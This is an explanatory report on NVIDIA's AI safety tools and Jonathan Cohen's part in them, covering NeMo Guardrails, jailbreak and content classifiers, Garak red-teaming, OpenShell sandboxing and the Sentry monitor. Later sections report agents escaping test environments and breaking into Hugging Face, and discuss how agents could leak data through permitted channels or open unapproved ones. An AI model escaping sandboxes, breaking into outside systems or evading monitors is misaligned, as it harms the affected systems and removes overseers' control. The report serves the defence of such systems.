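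Cohen's comparison is therefore more useful as advice than as a forecast. Companies should write down their policies, test whether the AI follows them and review its work. Many of their habits for managing people will carry over, but the results may not be as good. Cohen himself was wary of taking the comparison too far. He said elsewhere in the interview that he wasn't trying to anthropomorphise the technology, and when he spoke of "explaining" policies to digital employees, he added that he meant the word in quotation marks.

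### When AI systems talk to each other

Cohen was less confident about systems made up of several agents. He described them as a natural extension of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to an LLM before it answers. An LLM can't find out from documents what time it is in Paris, so it needs to use a tool, in this case a clock, or pass the question to another AI that specialises in telling the time.

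These agents may talk to each other in English, so every exchange between them now raises the same monitoring problems as a customer's conversation with a chatbot. Cohen would monitor all these exchanges with much the same tools. He thought this should be feasible because each agent has a narrow job, which makes odd behaviour easier to notice. If the main agent asks the timekeeping agent about the weather, or starts speaking to it in rhyme, something has probably gone wrong and an engineer should look into it.

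Testing is harder, because the same system can handle different requests in very different ways. A main agent that can choose among five others at each of four steps has 625 possible routes, even without counting differences in what the agents say. Cohen expected it to get harder and harder to check in advance that everything looks right.

Cohen suggested doing what careful programmers do, which is to write checks into their code for what must be true before a function runs and after it finishes. For the timekeeping agent, the checks would be that the request names a place and the reply is a time of day. Agents are too varied for all such conditions to be exact, so he expected guardrails and monitoring to become a fuzzier version of these checks.

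Checks like these are good at catching strange behaviour but much worse at catching plausible mistakes, such as a time that is an hour off or a correctly formatted refund that the customer isn't owed. They also cover only the channels the company knows about and would miss anything sent through one that agents opened without approval, so the company has to limit which channels its agents can open as well as monitor the ones it gave them.

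### What people should still oversee

An audience member asked whether agents would become fully automated in critical sectors within five to ten years, or whether human oversight would remain necessary. Cohen called this mostly a question of policy. He said people already live with some autonomous software, and gave his spam filter as an example. He checked his spam folder much less often than he had ten years earlier because he had come to trust the filter.

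Cohen thought it would be dangerous if people automated more and more of the world in ways they could no longer see into. He found it hard to imagine a responsible company letting an AI carry out a critical business function without human oversight any time soon. He predicted that compliance rules would force companies to keep people involved until they were really confident in the technology, though he admitted he didn't know what that would mean.

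That is a significant gap because oversight can fade without anyone deciding to end it, as with the spam filter. People check less as the software improves, so they become less likely to notice if it gets worse. Nobody minds much when all they lose is an email, but a company that wants to keep meaningful oversight of more important work would have to decide in advance how much people should check, and stick to it even when they keep finding nothing wrong.

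Cohen expected that over the next five years or so, AI would take over much of the routine work and people would supervise it. He returned to the example of expense claims to explain why this could be safe even with an imperfect system. If the AI wrongly rejects a claim, the employee will complain and a person can correct the mistake. But employees are unlikely to appeal if the AI approves a claim that is too high, so the company would also need to audit some of the claims the AI approved.

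## How has NVIDIA's safety software changed since 2023, and what part has Cohen played?

Since 2023 NVIDIA has rebuilt most of the checks in NeMo Guardrails to make them faster and more accurate. It has also added OpenShell, separate software that restricts what an AI agent can do on a computer. Cohen co-wrote the paper on the original toolkit and presented OpenShell in a keynote in November 2026. In its accounts of most of the products in between, NVIDIA names other people or only the company.

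### A second version of Colang

Colang 1.0, the language used for the politics rail described earlier, suits a typed chat in which the user and the bot take turns. But in a spoken conversation, a caller may interrupt the bot mid-sentence. An agent may also have to keep talking while it waits for a database to respond.

In 2024 NVIDIA rewrote both the language and the program that runs it. The release text, *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*, describes an engine that can run several flows at once and match each against a stream of events. The furniture shop could have one flow that takes an order and another that starts whenever the customer asks for a human. NVIDIA also intended flows for agents, where they would steer a business process from one step to the next.

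Colang 2.0 has been slow to replace 1.0. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still lists 2.0 as a beta and 1.0 as the default, so the shop's politics rail would work today as written.

### Small models in place of prompts

The 2023 moderation rails put a yes-or-no question to a general-purpose LLM. In January 2025 NVIDIA released three NIM services that give this work to small models, each specialised for one kind of check:

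- Content safety looks for biased or harmful replies.
- Topic control keeps a conversation on the subjects the company has approved.
- Jailbreak detection looks for messages written to make the model ignore its limits.

NVIDIA trained the content-safety model on its Aegis dataset, a public collection of more than 35,000 samples that people had labelled for safety problems and jailbreak attempts. Labelled examples can teach a model how people judge borderline cases, such as a worried question about an overdose, better than a short written instruction can. Small models answer faster and need less computing power, so a hospital or warehouse could run them on its own equipment.

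But a developer who wanted to change what the 2023 rail classified as harmful could rewrite its prompt, whereas changing what a trained model classifies as harmful may require retraining it. In the 2023 paper's terms, the new services put something like an embedded rail inside a programmable one. The developer still decides what happens when the model flags a message, but has less control over which messages it flags.

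NVIDIA said NeMo Guardrails was used by the telephone-software company Amdocs, the retailer Lowe's and Cerence AI, which makes voice assistants for cars. An executive at Cerence said the toolkit helped it give "sensible, mindful and hallucination-free responses". None of the three new services checks facts, so any help in preventing hallucinations would have to come from the toolkit's other rails, which made many errors in the 2023 tests. NVIDIA's announcement gave no error rates for the new models.

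NVIDIA did promote Garak, an open-source tool from its research group that customers can use to find some of the errors themselves. Garak sends an AI system large numbers of hostile or awkward prompts and reports which ones succeed. This helps with a weakness of the 2023 tests, in which nobody had written the harmful prompts specifically to get past the rails. However, a standard set of attacks is still easier to prepare for than a determined attacker.

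NVIDIA later used Garak to score its "safety recipe", a set of tools and methods for making open models safer. NVIDIA reported that the recipe raised one model's "product security" from 56% to 63% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The score is the percentage of Garak's tests on which the model did better than average compared with other models, not the percentage of attacks it resisted. A model could therefore score well and still fail often if the average was poor.

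NVIDIA now supplies its safety models under the Nemotron name and says they can detect unsafe content in images as well as text. A text-only check would miss a threat in a photograph of a handwritten note. The toolkit must stay compatible with these models, because it can act on their results only if it can read them. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.1 included a fix so that the content-safety rails read Nemotron 3.5's responses correctly.

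### Running the checks side by side

Delay was one of the main drawbacks of the 2023 design, which made its LLM calls one after another. Version 0.15 of the toolkit added the option to run the input rails in parallel, and likewise the output rails. If three checks take 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, a customer waits 0.9 seconds when they run in sequence but only about 0.4 seconds when they run in parallel. The company still pays for all three, and the customer still waits twice, once for the checks on the message and again for the checks on the reply.

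Version 0.21 added a new engine designed to run the content, topic and jailbreak checks in parallel. Developers have to switch it on, and the toolkit reverts to its older engine if the new one doesn't support the flows in use. A company with elaborate custom flows may therefore benefit less.

NVIDIA reports on its product page that running five rails in parallel on GPUs adds about half a second. In the 2023 apple pie example, refusing one request took just over three seconds. The two tests used different models and probably different hardware, but many customers wouldn't notice a half-second delay.

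The accuracy figure is harder to interpret because NVIDIA's summary of the result gives a ratio without the starting point. NVIDIA states that the five rails raise compliance with a company's policies by a factor of 1.5, though it gives the factor as 1.4 elsewhere on the same page. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so a factor of 1.5 means that the system complied at most two-thirds of the time before NVIDIA added the rails. If compliance rose from 60% to 90%, one response in ten still broke the policy, and if it rose from 40%, it reached only 60%, which few companies would accept.

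NVIDIA's benchmark of its own product also doesn't separate missed harms from harmless requests that the rails blocked by mistake. NVIDIA did report both in its January 2024 test of a prompted rail, where false alarms were the bigger problem. A company choosing between guardrail products needs both numbers for each, measured on the same messages by somebody who isn't selling any of them, so NVIDIA's benchmark isn't enough.

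### From checking words to limiting actions

An agent can delete a file or send a customer list to the wrong place without writing anything objectionable, so a rail that reads messages may miss the agent's most serious actions. In *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, NVIDIA's safety and security teams distinguish controls that influence what an agent tries to do from controls that determine what it can do. Prompts and a model's training are controls of the first kind. Most of NeMo Guardrails seems to be as well, since its rails depend on how a model interprets the conversation.

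OpenShell limits what an agent can do. Suppose the furniture shop wants an agent to answer questions about deliveries. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software starts the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and blocks any access the shop's policy doesn't grant. The policy might let the agent read the orders database and nothing else.

When the agent asks for an order, a separate program called the supervisor compares the request with the policy. The supervisor can let the agent read an order but not change one, even when both requests go to the same system. It also holds the real password for the database and supplies it only after approving the request, so the agent never has it and can't leak it. The same limits apply to any code the agent writes and runs. OpenShell records each request it allows or refuses.

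A company with many agents can manage their policies from one place, called the gateway. OpenShell also includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy stay within limits the company has set. If they don't, it can produce an example of an action that would break those limits. This is useful because people are bad at working out what a long list of permissions allows in combination. The proof covers only the permissions as the company has described them, and it can't show that the company chose sensible limits.

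Unlike the 2023 rails, this kind of control doesn't depend on how an LLM interprets a message. But NVIDIA overstated the protection in an early description of OpenShell, which said that an agent could not leak private data "even if compromised". If the policy lets an agent read customer records and send email, the agent can email those records. The later article on agent security is more careful. It lists the movement of data through permitted connections as a common weakness of agent systems, and says that enforcement "is not infallible" because the policy itself can be wrong.

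OpenShell also cannot detect whether a customer is telling the truth, so a shop whose agent can issue refunds would still want a conversational rail or a human check. NVIDIA recommends that a person approve high-impact changes made by agents that work on live business systems, which is close to the human oversight that Cohen favoured in 2024.

### Monitoring from a separate chip

NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and entered outside systems. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, a monitoring program that runs on a different chip from the agent. NVIDIA (2026) compared the platform's aim to that of the browser tab, which isolates each web page so that a malicious one can't infect the rest of the computer.

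Sentry runs on BlueField-4, an NVIDIA chip that handles the data moving in and out of a computer. An agent that gained control of its own computer might be able to interfere with safety software there, but it would find it much harder to reach a program on separate hardware. In NVIDIA's largest new systems, the chip also sits on the only route between the agent's computer and the AI model. Blocking that route would cut the agent off from the model that chooses its next step.

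The browser comparison is a good one, partly because it also shows the limits of isolation. Isolating web pages made it much harder for a bad site to take over a computer, but people still type their passwords into fake banking sites. An agent with broad permissions could likewise do harm without leaving its sandbox.

ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice president of enterprise AI, went further at the press briefing. He said that "from what we know" the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July if AI developers had been using it when they tested their models. This is plausible, since the platform blocks connections that a policy doesn't allow. But Boitano was describing how the design should have worked in a past incident. A fairer test would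 be to have capable agents try to break out of the platform.

Boitano also said that Sentry can quarantine a suspicious agent "in milliseconds". That figure doesn't show how often Sentry would miss a dangerous agent or stop one that was doing its job, and NVIDIA's guardrail figures leave out the same two errors. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented the technology in Berlin on 21 October. Shahaf (2026), in *מנכ"ל אנבידיה*, noted that Huang did not say whether it would prevent the next such attack.

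The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been calling for a coordinated slowdown in AI development so that safety work could catch up. Huang described rogue agents as an engineering problem that developers can solve, and the announcement argued for faster safety research. NVIDIA has a stake in how people see the problem because it sells the hardware for this approach. OpenShell is open source, and developers can extend it to run on rival companies' chips, but the hardware layer uses NVIDIA's own chips, unlike in 2023, when the whole toolkit could run without one.

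NVIDIA said more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were using the platform at its launch. On 1 December it added IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow to its list of OpenShell adopters. It also reported that security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco were running models that classify agents' behaviour up to 20 times faster on new NVIDIA hardware. These companies still want a model to judge what an agent is doing, even with firm limits on what it can do. The adoption figures are evidence of demand but don't show that the limits hold.

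### Cohen's keynote in Seoul

At NVIDIA's AI Day in Seoul on 9 November 2026, Cohen described agents as a new computing platform, Han (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea. He said that LLMs are powerful and flexible but costly to run and hard to predict, and argued that agents can make up for these weaknesses by combining a language model's intelligence with the efficiency of ordinary software. He had described the same trade-off in 2024, between a script and a free conversation, and had also favoured a mixture of the two then.

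Much of the keynote was about cost. Cohen presented Switchyard, which sends hard tasks to a powerful model and easy ones to a cheaper model. In NVIDIA's internal tests, it kept the success rate at 80% while cutting the cost to about a third of that of using the powerful model alone. One task in five still failed, which is a good reason to limit what an agent can do when it goes wrong.

He also described how the Korean company Naver Cloud was building its own model by combining Nemotron's methods and data with Korean material. In the podcast the year before, he had suggested that a national project might use Nemotron this way.

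On security, Kwon reported that Cohen warned that limits set for each agent separately may not hold when several agents cooperate. Kwon also reported that NVIDIA offered OpenShell as its answer. Cohen sounded more worried than he had in 2024, when he expected each agent's narrow job to make odd behaviour easier to notice.

OpenShell has features that could help. A company can use the gateway to set rules for a whole group of agents, and an agent that creates helpers can't give them more access than its own limits allow. An engineer could also use the records to reconstruct what several agents did together. But someone still has to decide what the group should be able to do, which is harder than writing a policy for one agent. Neither Kwon nor Han reported any test of OpenShell on cooperating agents.

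### What Cohen did, and what others did

Cohen's documented part in these products varies a great deal:

| Product | Cohen's documented part | Others named |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (2023) | Presented it to the press and co-wrote the paper | Rebedea, Dinu, Sreedhar and Parisien, his co-authors |
| Colang 2.0 and later versions of the toolkit | Not named in NVIDIA's release notes | None |
| Safety NIM services (January 2025) | Not named in the announcement; had discussed NIM in general in 2024 | None from NVIDIA |
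| Nemotron | Spoke about the model family in 2025 and 2026, but not specifically about its safety models | Bryan Catanzaro, who discussed it with him in 2025 |
| OpenShell | Presented it in Seoul | Boitano and Huang, who also presented it |
| Open Agent Safety Platform (September 2026) | Not named in the announcement | John Myers, Alex Watson, Ali Golshan and Ofir Arkin, who wrote it; Boitano, who briefed the press |

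Cohen and Huang have both presented OpenShell, but that doesn't show that either of them designed it. Companies seldom list everyone who worked on a product, and Cohen, as a vice president of applied research, may well have overseen some of this work without putting his name to it. There is firm evidence that he had a part in the 2023 toolkit and has publicly advocated the later software, but it's unclear how much of that software he shaped.
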